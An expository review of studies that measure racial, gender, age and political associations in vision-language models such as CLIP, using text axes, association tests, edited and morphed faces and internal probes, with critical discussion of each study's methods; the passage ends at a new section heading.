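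These are the model's probabilities, which may reflect stereotypes in the captions. The theorem also applies only to the text embeddings. Even if changing "young" to "old" shifted the embedding identically in every phrase, sorting pictures along that direction could still put them in the wrong order by age.

Trager and colleagues also prove results under a weaker condition, which is that the most likely age word for a given picture is the same whichever gender word accompanies it. Replacing the phrase embeddings with their nearest additive approximation then leaves the prediction unchanged. A small amount of dependence between categories therefore does not change the classification, though it may still affect scores.

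The additive approximation is easy to compute. The vector for "old" is the average embedding of "old woman", "old man" and so on, minus the overall average. Trager and colleagues call this vector an "ideal word". They tested ideal words on pictures each labelled with one of 245 objects and one of 115 adjectives. CLIP chose the right pair for 7.7% of pictures with all 28,175 full phrases, 10.0% with separate phrases for the object and the adjective, and 11.5% with only 360 ideal words. On a collection of shoes, full phrases did better than ideal words, with 12.4% against 10.8%. An axis built from averages over many phrases is usually safer than one built from a single pair, and the same averaging can help keep gender from influencing a classifier for hair colour.

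Parallel steps between phrases that share words are weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. Trager and colleagues repeated their analysis with a text encoder whose weights were random, and phrases such as "red car" and "red house" still formed roughly additive patterns, because the repeated word was enough to produce them. The pattern for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no words, appeared only in the trained encoder. Additivity was weaker for idioms such as "cold shoulder", which may matter for race because "black" and "white" are also colour words whose meaning depends on the noun that follows. The researchers did not test phrases for race.

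A text axis can order pictures only if differences between text embeddings correspond to differences between picture embeddings. One experiment suggests that they do for clothes. To find photographs of a particular shirt, researchers took the embedding of a sentence about "a shirt" and added the difference between the average embedding of pictures of that shirt and the average embedding of shirt pictures in general. Mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right picture in the results, multiplied by 100) rose from 17.6 with text alone to 37.0. Differences between embeddings can therefore roughly correspond across text and pictures even when the two kinds of embedding lie in different regions of the space.

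### What the impossibility proof covers

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) study spaces like CLIP's, in which all embeddings have length 1 and cosine similarity is the only measure of a match. They argue that such a space cannot represent basic content correctly and also handle even one of the following: which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation.

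The argument about attributes starts with a picture of two objects. Its embedding should be close to both objects and far from everything else, which places it halfway between theirs. An attribute such as "red" should move an object's embedding only slightly, toward the text embedding of "red". A red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball then have the same embedding, because both are sums of the same parts. If the same holds for people, an old woman beside a young man would have the same embedding as a young woman beside an old man.

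This limit applies to pictures with several objects or people. It does not rule out a good age or race axis for single faces, and the proof relies on attributes being additive. It also assumes more than the stated requirements, which are inequalities, such as a picture of a car and a ball being closer to "car" than to "dog". The proof places the picture at the exact point that maximises a sum of similarities, but a nearby point could satisfy the inequalities and still distinguish the two pairings.

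CLIP's mixed test results fit this reading. On artificial scenes that test which attribute belongs to which object, two versions of CLIP scored 20% and 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On composite pictures made from a dataset of natural colours, they scored 63% and 71%, against 50% for guessing. On two tests of negation, they scored 38% to 42%, against 25% for guessing. An axis from "American" to "not American" is therefore riskier than one between two positive descriptions.

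### Offering a list of labels

With more than two labels, zero-shot classification uses one axis for each pair. The 2021 audit by Agarwal and colleagues used 21 labels, which make 210 pairs. Fourteen labels combined FairFace's seven races with two genders. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP assigned one label to each of 10,000 FairFace pictures. The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that received a crime-related or non-human label.

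| Group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Black faces received the dehumanising labels nearly twice as often as any other group, while White and Indian faces received the crime-related labels most often. A single axis from favourable to unfavourable would not produce such different rankings for the two kinds of label. Men received crime-related labels more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%), and people under 20 received them more often than those aged 20 to 60 (about 18% against 12%).

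These percentages depend heavily on which other labels are available. Adding "child" halved the combined rate of both kinds of label for faces aged 10 to 19, but lowered it only from 13.9% to 13.4% for faces aged 30 to 39. The new label was a better match for young faces, but it didn't change any picture's similarity to "criminal". The rates therefore measure how often "criminal" scored higher than the other labels, not how close a group's faces are to it.

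The probability cut-off also affects which gendered associations are visible. Agarwal and colleagues used CLIP to score photographs of members of the US Congress against 300 occupations, and kept every label above a chosen probability. With a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering the threshold to 0.5%, without changing the scores, revealed "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

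### Measuring association without a cut-off

Embedding association tests avoid both the list of competing labels and the cut-off. They adapt a psychological test that measures how easily people pair one group with one set of words. For two sets of words *A* and *B*, each picture *x* gets the score

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(x,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(x,b)$$

With embeddings of length 1, this is the picture's score on the direction from the average of *B* to the average of *A*, so the test uses an ordinary text axis. It then compares the average score of two groups of pictures, *X* and *Y*:

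$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{(n_X-1)\sigma_X^2+(n_Y-1)\sigma_Y^2}{n_X+n_Y-2}}$$

Here $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the sizes of the groups, and $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations of their scores. The effect size *d* is the gap between the groups in units of the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves *d* unchanged. Some studies instead divide by the standard deviation of both groups' scores combined, which gives smaller values that are not comparable with these.

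If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, *d* can also be converted to an AUROC. A medium effect size of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, so the groups' scores still overlap a great deal.

### Testing "American" against self-identified race

In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used such tests on three models: CLIP, a variant called SLIP that also learned to match different crops of the same picture, and BLIP, which can also write text. They used 597 portraits with neutral expressions from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers were all recruited in the United States and reported their own race.

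The main test compared in-group words ("we", "our", "ourselves", "ours", "us", "familiar", "similar" and "here") with out-group words ("they", "their", "themselves", "theirs", "them", "other", "others" and "there"). Three further tests each used one phrase, describing "a photo of someone who" is patriotic, is an immigrant to America, or treats people of all races and backgrounds equally. The table gives the effect sizes. Positive values mean that the words or phrase were closer to White faces than to the other group's faces, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

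| Test | Model | White vs. Asian | White vs. Black | White vs. Latina/o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" over "they" | CLIP | 0.46 | −0.01 (n.s.) | 0.45 |
| | BLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | SLIP | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Patriotic | CLIP | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| | BLIP | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| | SLIP | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.15 (n.s.) |
| Immigrant | CLIP | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| | BLIP | −1.03 | −1.50 | −1.38 |
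| | SLIP | −1.06 | 0.12 (n.s.) | −1.71 |
| Treats races equally | CLIP | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |
| | BLIP | −0.97 | −3.10 | −1.09 |
| | SLIP | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.05 (n.s.) |

The results for Asian faces are the most consistent. In all three models, Asian faces were further than White faces from "we" and "patriotic", and closer to "immigrant". For other groups, the results depend on which words are used. In CLIP, Black and White faces did not differ on "we" and "they", but differed clearly on patriotism and slightly on immigration. These tests of being "American" therefore do not give each group a fixed position on a single axis.

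The phrase about equal treatment produced the largest effect but is the hardest to interpret, because it contains the word "races". The phrase may simply resemble captions that mention race, and those captions may mostly describe people who are not White. When BLIP captioned the same portraits, it mentioned the race of up to 36.7% of Asian people and up to 18.3% of Black people, but never that of a White person. Tests with a single phrase are prone to this problem because they have no contrasting phrase to cancel the effect of shared wording.

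Place names were also associated with race. Wolfe and Caliskan ranked equal numbers of faces from each group by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" each US state, then counted how many from each group were in the top quarter. In CLIP, the share of Black faces in the top quarter correlated at 0.90 with the Black share of the state's population. An axis built from these phrases to measure where people live would therefore also partly measure race, even though the phrases don't mention it.

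Effect sizes in the embeddings predicted BLIP's answers poorly. When asked "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latina/o people and 2.8% of Asian people. But its effect size on the "we" and "they" words was larger for White against Latina/o faces than for White against Asian faces. Wolfe and Caliskan used differently trained versions of BLIP for the two tests, which may explain some of the mismatch.

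They also had CLIP guide an image generator toward "an American person", starting from each portrait. The average brightness of people's foreheads rose by 35% for Black people, 15.7% for White people and 13% for Asian people, so the phrase did not simply move every face toward White skin. Part of the change may have occurred because the generator tends to produce brighter pictures in general.

### Different associations in text and pictures

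Wolfe and Caliskan compared pictures with words, while Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran association tests separately on CLIP's picture and text embeddings. One test measured how men and women were associated with career and family, and another measured how they were associated with science and the liberal arts. Other tests measured how groups defined by race, age, skin tone or weight were associated with pleasant and unpleasant things.

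The picture embeddings showed a statistically significant link between men and careers. In the text embeddings, the significant results were for race and for gender and science. The effect for gender and science was large and negative, which under the sign convention used links men with the liberal arts and women with science, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The corresponding effect in the picture embeddings was small, positive and not significant.

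If CLIP had one gender axis that worked the same way for pictures and text, this would be hard to explain. For embeddings of length 1, the top of the effect-size formula equals the dot product of two steps:

$$\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y=(\bar{x}_{\text{men}}-\bar{x}_{\text{women}})\cdot(\bar{a}_{\text{science}}-\bar{a}_{\text{arts}})$$

Where the product has a different sign in pictures than in text, at least one of the two steps must have a different direction. An axis made from words could then place women on the science side even if an axis made from pictures would not.

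However, the difference may lie in the step from the arts to science rather than in gender, because photographs that stand for "science" may show laboratories, while the words for it name school subjects. The statistics are also fairly weak. The small positive effect in the pictures could be chance, and the researchers mark results as significant from *p* < 0.1. With six tests on each kind of embedding, about one such result would be expected by chance. The findings count against assuming that one axis works for both pictures and text, but comparing the gender steps directly would be a better test.

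### Political axes and the meaning of zero

Different models can also give different results on the same axis. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) scored 301 artworks from the 15th to the 20th century with OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP and OpenCLIP, an openly available model with the same design as CLIP but trained on the public LAION collection. Each axis ran between two short descriptions, such as "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged". An artwork's score was its cosine similarity to one description minus its similarity to the other, and the sign of the score determined its classification. The table gives the percentage of artworks closer to the second description.

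| Axis | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical to politically engaged | 33.3 | 4 | 59.4 |
| Aesthetic to colonial | 69.6 | 81.8 | 9.2 |
| Canon to subversion | 74.9 | 72.3 | 85.8 |
| Building or landscape to human body or face | 59.7 | 52.1 | 6.9 |
| Dark to bright | 97.7 | – | 77.2 |

Boisnard concludes that political categories emerge in these spaces without anyone intending it, and that they take a different form in each model. By this account, SigLIP has learned the vocabulary of contemporary criticism, while OpenAI's CLIP has learned the hierarchies of museums.

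This reading is doubtful because large gaps also appear on axes without political content. OpenAI's CLIP put 20 percentage points more of the artworks on the bright side than SigLIP did, though brightness is a physical property of a picture. The highest and lowest models differ by 53 points on whether a picture shows a body or a building, almost as much as the 55 points on political engagement. The models also fall in opposite orders on the two most political axes. SigLIP classified the most artworks as politically engaged and the fewest as colonial, while OpenCLIP did the reverse.

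The position of zero could produce all of these gaps. If *m* is the average embedding of the artworks and *v* the direction of the axis, a picture's score is

$$x\cdot v=m\cdot v+(x-m)\cdot v$$

The term $m\cdot v$ is the same for every artwork. It depends on the model, on where its picture embeddings lie relative to its text embeddings, and on the exact wording of the poles. Changing this term shifts every artwork's score by the same amount, so the percentages can change completely while the order stays the same. Cutting each model's scores at their median instead would class half of the artworks as politically engaged in each of the three models.

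In Trager and colleagues' account, zero marks a picture for which the model gives both phrases the same probability. This does not mean the picture is politically neutral, because the model is comparing two strings of words as captions, and "political engaged" is an unusual caption. Trager and colleagues also note that the origin of the text embeddings has no universal meaning and does not represent an empty text, so meanings are better measured relative to each other.

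Many artworks were also almost equally similar to both poles. In OpenAI's CLIP, one African mask had a cosine of 0.139 to the apolitical pole and 0.136 to the political one. Even with the multiplier at its maximum of 100, the probabilities are only about 57% and 43%, but the mask still counts as apolitical.

Some of Boisnard's evidence compares the order of the artworks, which avoids the problem. African masks had the two highest political scores in SigLIP, while another mask had one of the lowest in OpenAI's CLIP, a difference that moving the zero could not produce. The order on the brightness axis differed too. OpenAI's CLIP ranked Joseph Kosuth's neon works among the brightest, although the photographs show them against black backgrounds and contain few bright pixels. SigLIP ranked Rembrandt's self-portraits among the darkest. The word "neon" in the captions may have influenced OpenAI's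 CLIP more than the darkness of the pictures did.

The models therefore associate different things with the same words, but the cause is uncertain. Boisnard suggests that captions for African art often discuss colonialism or resistance, which would explain why SigLIP places the masks near "political". He could not check this because the training data of SigLIP and OpenAI's CLIP are not public. He also acknowledges that other wordings would probably give different results. Future work could build each pole from many phrasings and test whether the masks stay in the same position.

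SigLIP's scores have an average standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.044 for OpenCLIP, and he also takes this smaller spread as a sign of coherence. But each model learns its own multiplier for cosine similarities, so a small difference in one model may matter as much as a larger difference in another. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation, as the association tests do, would remove this difference in scale.

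### From politicians' names to pictures

In a University of Chicago master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) fitted an axis to the names of politicians instead of using two opposed phrases. He prompted language models with the name of each member of the 116th US Congress and recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text. He then used linear regression to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score from that activity. The score is a standard measure that places legislators from liberal to conservative according to their votes.

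Zhang applied the resulting directions to pictures in Qwen3-VL, a generative model that turns patches of a picture into the same kind of internal vectors as words. He averaged the scores over each picture. For 550 official portraits, the average correlated at 0.54 with the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. For 1,367 pictures that members of Congress posted on Twitter, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging by politician. Correlations do not depend on the zero point, so these results avoid the main weakness of the artwork percentages.

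These results do not show that the model detects ideology from faces. It may recognise the politicians, whose names Zhang used to fit the direction, or it may separate Democrats from Republicans by cues such as gender and race, which are distributed differently in the two parties. When Zhang scored 25,000 ordinary photographs, the liberal end included diverse crowds, Pride symbols and public transport, and the conservative end included cowboys, cattle and open country. A political axis may therefore partly measure the demographics of the people in a picture. Correlations within each party, or among politicians of the same race and gender, would help distinguish these explanations.

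Zhang also tested whether the direction could steer a model's output by adding a multiple of it to the activity of selected attention heads. In Janus-Pro, which generates text and pictures, steering "a politician" to the left gave softer facial expressions, and steering to the right gave a stiffer posture. Steering "Hillary Clinton" far to the left produced a high-collared Zhongshan suit and a surrounding crowd, while steering far to the right produced a black leather jacket. These are a few striking examples, and strong steering with a random direction might also change clothes and expressions.

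The text experiments show that a direction that predicts politicians' positions well can have unpredictable effects when used to steer a model. When Zhang steered LLaMA-2 to the left, it labelled more statements as conservative, as if its reference point for the centre had moved. In LLaMA-3.1, the same procedure mostly had the opposite effect, and which way the labels shifted depended on the number of attention heads.

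## Experiments that change one thing in the picture

Any comparison between photographs of different people can mix up several differences, as with the politicians' portraits. Suppose smiling raises a picture's score for "friendly" by 0.010 and race has no effect on it. If 70% of the people in one racial group's photographs smile and 40% in another's do, the first group's average will still be 0.003 higher. Lighting, pose, clothes and setting can also create false differences or hide real ones.

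FairFace has no labels for smiles or lighting, so researchers can't easily correct for them. They can instead make pictures that differ in only one respect. An image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and changing those numbers slightly changes the picture slightly, for example by making a face look a little older.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change only the race and gender of each face in 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose a salary bracket and a level of education for each person. The researchers compared its answers with those for VisBias, a collection of ordinary photographs, using a measure that is 0 when a group gets the same mix of answers as everyone else. For Black people, the salary measure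 was 19.4 on the ordinary photographs and 3.9 on the edited ones, while the education measure was 2.5 on the ordinary photographs and 4.9 on the edited ones. Uncontrolled surroundings seem to exaggerate some differences and mask others, although the two collections also show different people.

### Faces with six adjustable attributes

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on 18,000 synthetic faces that other researchers had generated. Each of 100 starting faces had six versions, one for every combination of three races (Asian, Black and White) and two genders. Each version had 29 variations: nine in age, nine in smiling, seven in lighting and four in pose. Human raters checked that the changes had worked, and their average ratings showed no sign that the changes worked better for some groups than for others. Because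 each variation changes only one attribute, the pictures can't show whether a smile has a different effect on an old face than on a young one.

The text prompts came from two psychological theories of how people judge strangers. One theory uses warmth and competence. The other uses agency (roughly, status and power), beliefs (progressive or conservative) and communion (roughly, warmth). The researchers put each adjective *d* into four templates, such as "a photo of a friendly person", and subtracted the similarity to the same template without the adjective:

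$$\Delta(x,d)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left(x\cdot t_{j,d}-x\cdot t_{j}\right)$$

The subtraction is necessary because groups already differ in their similarity to "a photo of a person", which was highest for Asian women and lowest for Black men.

The researchers measured how far apart the scores were for pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Scores for two different people of the same race and gender were further apart than those for any of these pairs. The ranking depends partly on how widely each attribute varies in the pictures, since going from a frown to a broad grin is a large change.

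As faces went from frowning to smiling, scores for high-agency words such as "powerful" rose and scores for low-agency words such as "powerless" fell, with a correlation of −0.99. When the lighting changed, by contrast, favourable and unfavourable scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.93. A face can therefore score higher on "friendly" just because it is evenly lit. Subtracting the score for "unfriendly" would cancel much of the lighting effect.

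Hausladen and colleagues also report effect sizes for race and gender, averaged over the theories' dimensions. Positive values mean the first group was closer to the adjectives. UTKFace is another collection of real photographs.

| Comparison | Synthetic faces | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian vs. Black | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Asian vs. White | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| White vs. Black | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
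| Men vs. women | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.36 |

The race effects are small to medium and similar in all three collections, so the synthetic faces give much the same results as real ones in this respect. However, these figures were calculated without subtracting the neutral template, so the high values for Asian faces may partly reflect their greater similarity to "person". Averages over a whole race or gender can also hide differences between combinations of the two.

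### What additive effects would predict

Black women had the most extreme scores. When frowning, they scored lowest of the six groups on seven of the eight dimensions. On competence, they scored lowest of any group when smiling least and highest when smiling most.

If race and gender each add a fixed amount to a score, the scores of three groups determine the fourth:

$$s_{\text{Black women}}=s_{\text{Black men}}+s_{\text{White women}}-s_{\text{White men}}$$

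If smiling also adds a fixed amount to the score, the curves of score against smiling must be parallel for all groups. The competence curve for Black women crosses the others, so the effect of smiling depends on the group. Because a score is a dot product, additive embeddings would give additive scores on every axis. The crossing therefore rules out exactly additive embeddings for these faces.

It does not yet show that race and gender interact. The following example is invented, and its last row is calculated with the formula above.

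| Group | Frowning | Smiling |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 10 | 11 |
| White women | 9 | 12 |
| Black men | 9 | 12 |
| Black women | 8 | 13 |

Black women go from the lowest score to the highest between frowning and smiling because the race and gender effects both reverse. The two effects add up exactly at each expression, so these extreme scores are compatible with separate race and gender effects that happen to reinforce each other.

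The results for age are better evidence of an interaction. Competence scores stayed roughly constant with age for men and fell for White women. If the effects of race and gender added up at every age, the scores of Black women should have fallen about as fast as those of White women, but they fell faster. In middle age, warmth scores were at their lowest for Black women and their highest for White women. Hausladen and colleagues did not fit an additive model, so we don't know how far the scores depart from one, and an additive approximation might still work well for most faces.

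Neither age pattern is clear in FairFace or UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled smiles, lighting and poses hide the patterns there, but the patterns could also be a quirk of the synthetic faces. Labelling smiles and lighting in the real photographs would help decide between these explanations. If the first is right, the patterns should appear once the analysis takes smiles and lighting into account.

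The study also used only one version of CLIP. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues examined 43 versions in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*. They found human-like impressions of faces, but impressions of traits that a picture can't show appeared only in models with the largest training set. Results about competence or warmth may therefore not hold for models trained on less data.

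### Two versions of the same photograph

Chen and colleagues used their edited photographs to test generative models in a similar way. They showed a model two versions of the same photograph and asked which person looked likely to earn more, which looked better educated, or which it would rather approach for directions. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept only consistent answers.

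The models mostly chose the male version for income and the female version for safety. For income, they usually chose white men and usually passed over Black women. Since the preferred gender depends on the question, a single axis from unfavourable to favourable can't explain the answers.

For income, one group won more than 90% of the time in 79% of Gemini's pairings between groups. The underlying differences were not necessarily large, because the two versions are almost identical and even a slight preference can decide every comparison. The researchers discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer, and refusals were most common for the question about safety.

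In another test, the models recommended a salary for a person with a given occupation, biography and portrait. Changing only the face changed the recommendation, but the size and sometimes the direction of the gap between races varied by model and occupation, with the largest gaps for chief executives.

### Where a morphed face changes label

Morphing changes a face from one category to another gradually, rather than in a single step as editing does, so it can show where a model's classification changes. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) uses morphing to test CLIP for hypodescent (the one-drop rule), the tendency to assign people of mixed ancestry to the minority group.

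One experiment used an image generator to blend portraits of Asian, Black and Latina/o volunteers from the Chicago Face Database into portraits of White volunteers of the same gender. Each series had 21 pictures in steps of 5%, with 1,000 series for each pair of groups. The experiment compared each picture's similarity to "a photo of a White person" with its similarity to the same phrase naming the minority group instead. The table shows the percentage of pictures closer to the minority phrase, for different shares of the minority face in the mix.

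| Series | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
| Latina–White women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Black–White women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Black–White men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
| Asian–White men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Latino–White men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

Most Asian–White and Latina–White women's faces kept the minority label until the minority face made up only about 20% of the mix. For Black–White women's faces, the label changed at about 40%. For men's faces, the interpolated switch points were all close to the midpoint, at about 48% for Black–White, 52% for Asian–White and 53% for Latino–White. The evidence for hypodescent therefore comes mostly from women's faces, whereas earlier experiments with human viewers found a stronger effect for men's.

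Within each pair of races, gender seems to add a fairly constant amount to the race score, without changing how strongly the score responds to the mix. If the scores at each step follow bell curves of equal width, each percentage corresponds to a distance from the cut-off in standard deviations. Asian–White women then score 1.2, 1.3 and 1.3 standard deviations higher on "Asian" than Asian–White men at the three steps in the table. For Latina/o–White faces, the differences are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and for Black–White faces they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. An axis from "White" to "Asian" therefore partly measures gender.

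### What an off-centre boundary implies

Let $s_W$ be the score of the White face on the axis from "White" to the minority label, and $s_M$ the score of the minority face. If the embedding moves in a straight line as the share *q* of the minority face grows, the score is

$$s(q)=s_W+q\,(s_M-s_W)$$

The label changes where the score is zero, at $q^*=-s_W/(s_M-s_W)$. This boundary is at the midpoint only if the scores at the two ends have equal size and opposite sign. With scores of −0.01 for the White face and 0.04 for the Asian one, the boundary is at 0.01/0.05, or 20% of the way from the White face to the Asian one.

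An off-centre boundary is therefore not evidence against a race direction. The zero may be in the wrong place even if the scores are in the right order, as with the artworks scored for political engagement. But someone who uses CLIP with phrases gets that zero as the cut-off, so the bias still affects the labels.

Wolfe and colleagues' other main finding is that as Black men's faces turned into White men's, the average similarity to "Black" fell but the similarity to "White" hardly changed. The similarity to "White" also stayed close to the similarity to "a photo of a person", which mentions no race. Nearly all of the change in score therefore came from the "Black" phrase. The direction from White to Black faces is almost at right angles to the embedding of "White", and replacing "White" with "person" in the axis would change the order of the faces very little.

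The researchers conclude that White is the default race in CLIP and that other groups are defined by their difference from it. They also cite the finding that, across the pictures, similarity to "person" correlated at 0.60 to 0.82 with similarity to "White", but only at 0.11 to 0.40 with similarity to the minority labels. This is weaker support, because two similarity scores that are both unaffected by race will still correlate through whatever else varies, such as picture quality.

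Hausladen and colleagues tested this more directly with synthetic faces. They found that 51% of White faces were closer to the neutral phrase than to the phrase naming their race, compared with 1% of Black faces and 0.05% of Asian faces. This may be because people rarely write "White" in captions for pictures of White people, so a model trained on captions learns only a weak link between the word and such faces. BLIP's captions, which never mentioned that a person was White, fit this explanation.

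On average, the label "mixed race" was the best match for the intermediate Black–White pictures, but similarity to it was higher toward the Black end instead of peaking in the middle. That similarity therefore seems to reflect distance from the White default more than a blend of the two groups.

### Faceless workers in generative models

The pictures in all these experiments show a face. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) instead used over 800 generated pictures of workers in 15 occupations, with faces missing or hidden so that a viewer could not tell the person's gender. Three of the four generative models it tested almost never mentioned gender when asked what the person was doing. When asked to guess whether the person was male or female, all four usually answered "male". The table gives the percentage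 of "male" answers for some of the occupations, next to the percentage of workers in that occupation in the United States who are women.

| Occupation | Women in the job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
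| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

To see whether the models' internal vectors lean the same way, the researchers scored visual tokens, the vectors for patches of the picture that pass through the language model's layers along with the words. They projected each token *t* at each layer $\ell$ into the space of the model's text embeddings and found the *k* = 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female terms. The score is

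$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k}g_i$$

where $N_k$ is the set of nearest words, and $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. A token with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest lean in either direction.

Several checks suggest that the score measures something about gender. Scenes without people scored close to zero, and shuffling the male and female labels removed 98% of the signal. A linear probe trained on people of visible gender was 97% accurate at layer 4. On the faceless workers, its estimates correlated with the new score at 0.52, so the two methods agree only partly there. A probe trained on visible gender is least reliable when there is no visible person to classify.

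For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male throughout the network. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female, peaked about three quarters of the way through, and then weakened. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers and fell sharply near the end, sometimes to the male side. This late decline in the female lean was milder in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. This suggests that instruction tuning strengthened the decline but did not create it.

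Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret this as a filter that suppresses female associations before the model answers. But the layer curves show only a correlation, and the models' design gives a reason to doubt this interpretation. A model's answer comes from the vector at the last text position, which can use only the visual tokens' states from before the final layer. Their states after that layer cannot affect the answer, so the decline there may accompany the "male" answers without causing them.

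The researchers also intervened in the network, which gives causal evidence about the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL, they took the difference between the average embeddings of female and male words, rescaled it to a vector *d* of length 1, and removed that direction from every visual token *h* at layer 16:

$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses (from 13 to 6 of 20 pictures) and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers (from 12 to 8 of 20). A direction defined only by words therefore changed the model's answers to questions about pictures.

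Next, they compared pictures of visible women and men to get a second direction, and added it to the visual tokens for three occupations. In the middle layers of Qwen2-VL, this raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Adding it in the late layers did not change the answers, possibly because the information had already passed to the text. The experiment shows that the direction can control the answer when the added signal is strong enough, but not how much the model relied on it in the original pictures. Neither experiment identifies what weakens the female signal near the end of the network.

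A final test changed only the colour of clothes. A pink hat roughly halved the male lean for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for nurses compared with blue ones. If the generated pictures differ only in colour, the colour caused the change in score. The model may have classified the person as a woman, or the pink cloth may lie close to female words simply because the word "pink" does. Comparing the models' gender predictions for each colour would help distinguish these explanations.

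### Stereotypes in the generated pictures

A controlled experiment shows how a model responds to a change in the picture, but the generator determines what that change looks like, and generators learn from collections of pictures with biases of their own. If a generator drew Black women's frowns as angrier than other people's, CLIP's extreme scores might partly be a response to the expression. The raters' average judgements are evidence against a large difference of this kind, but Hausladen and colleagues' pictures did contain smaller unintended differences. Asian faces had the lightest backgrounds and White faces the darkest, and the brightness of backgrounds and clothes differed slightly between women and men.

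Wolfe and colleagues warn that a generator trained mostly on White faces may lighten skin. That would make faces at the midpoint look Whiter and hypodescent harder to detect, so it can't explain the results for women. But a "50%" morph is halfway between two faces in the generator's internal representation, and it may not look halfway to a person. Asking people to label the same morphs would show where they place the boundary between races.

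The image generator may have given the faceless workers subtle gender cues. A human annotator discarded pictures with visible markers of gender, but broad shoulders or large hands could remain, and the generator may draw them more often for firefighters than for nurses. Some "male" answers would then be reasonable readings of the picture. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs and found similar layer curves, with correlations of 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses. This check used only ten photographs per condition, and the nurse set also included doctors, so it can rule out only large differences.

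Editing real photographs leaves the generator less to invent. Chen and colleagues found much larger changes inside the face than outside it, and GPT-4o recognised the intended race in 97.9% of the edited pictures it checked. The recognition check can't detect stereotyping, because an exaggerated face would be even easier to recognise. In 12.1% of the pictures, the expression differed from the usual one for that photograph, but leaving these out barely changed the results for safety. Some edits also put a woman's face on a man's body or the reverse. The salary gap between men and women was 14.8% in those pictures and 11.2% in those where face and body matched, so the mismatch did not create the gap, though it may have widened it.

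Race is also harder than clothing colour to change on its own. To make a face look Latino, an editor changes skin tone and facial features together, and sometimes hair. The experiment therefore measures the effect of that editor's version of a Latino face, and other faces that people would label Latino could have a different effect. Chen and colleagues found broadly similar patterns with other editors, but those editors may have learned to depict Latino faces the same way from similar pictures.

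## Single neurons and sparse features

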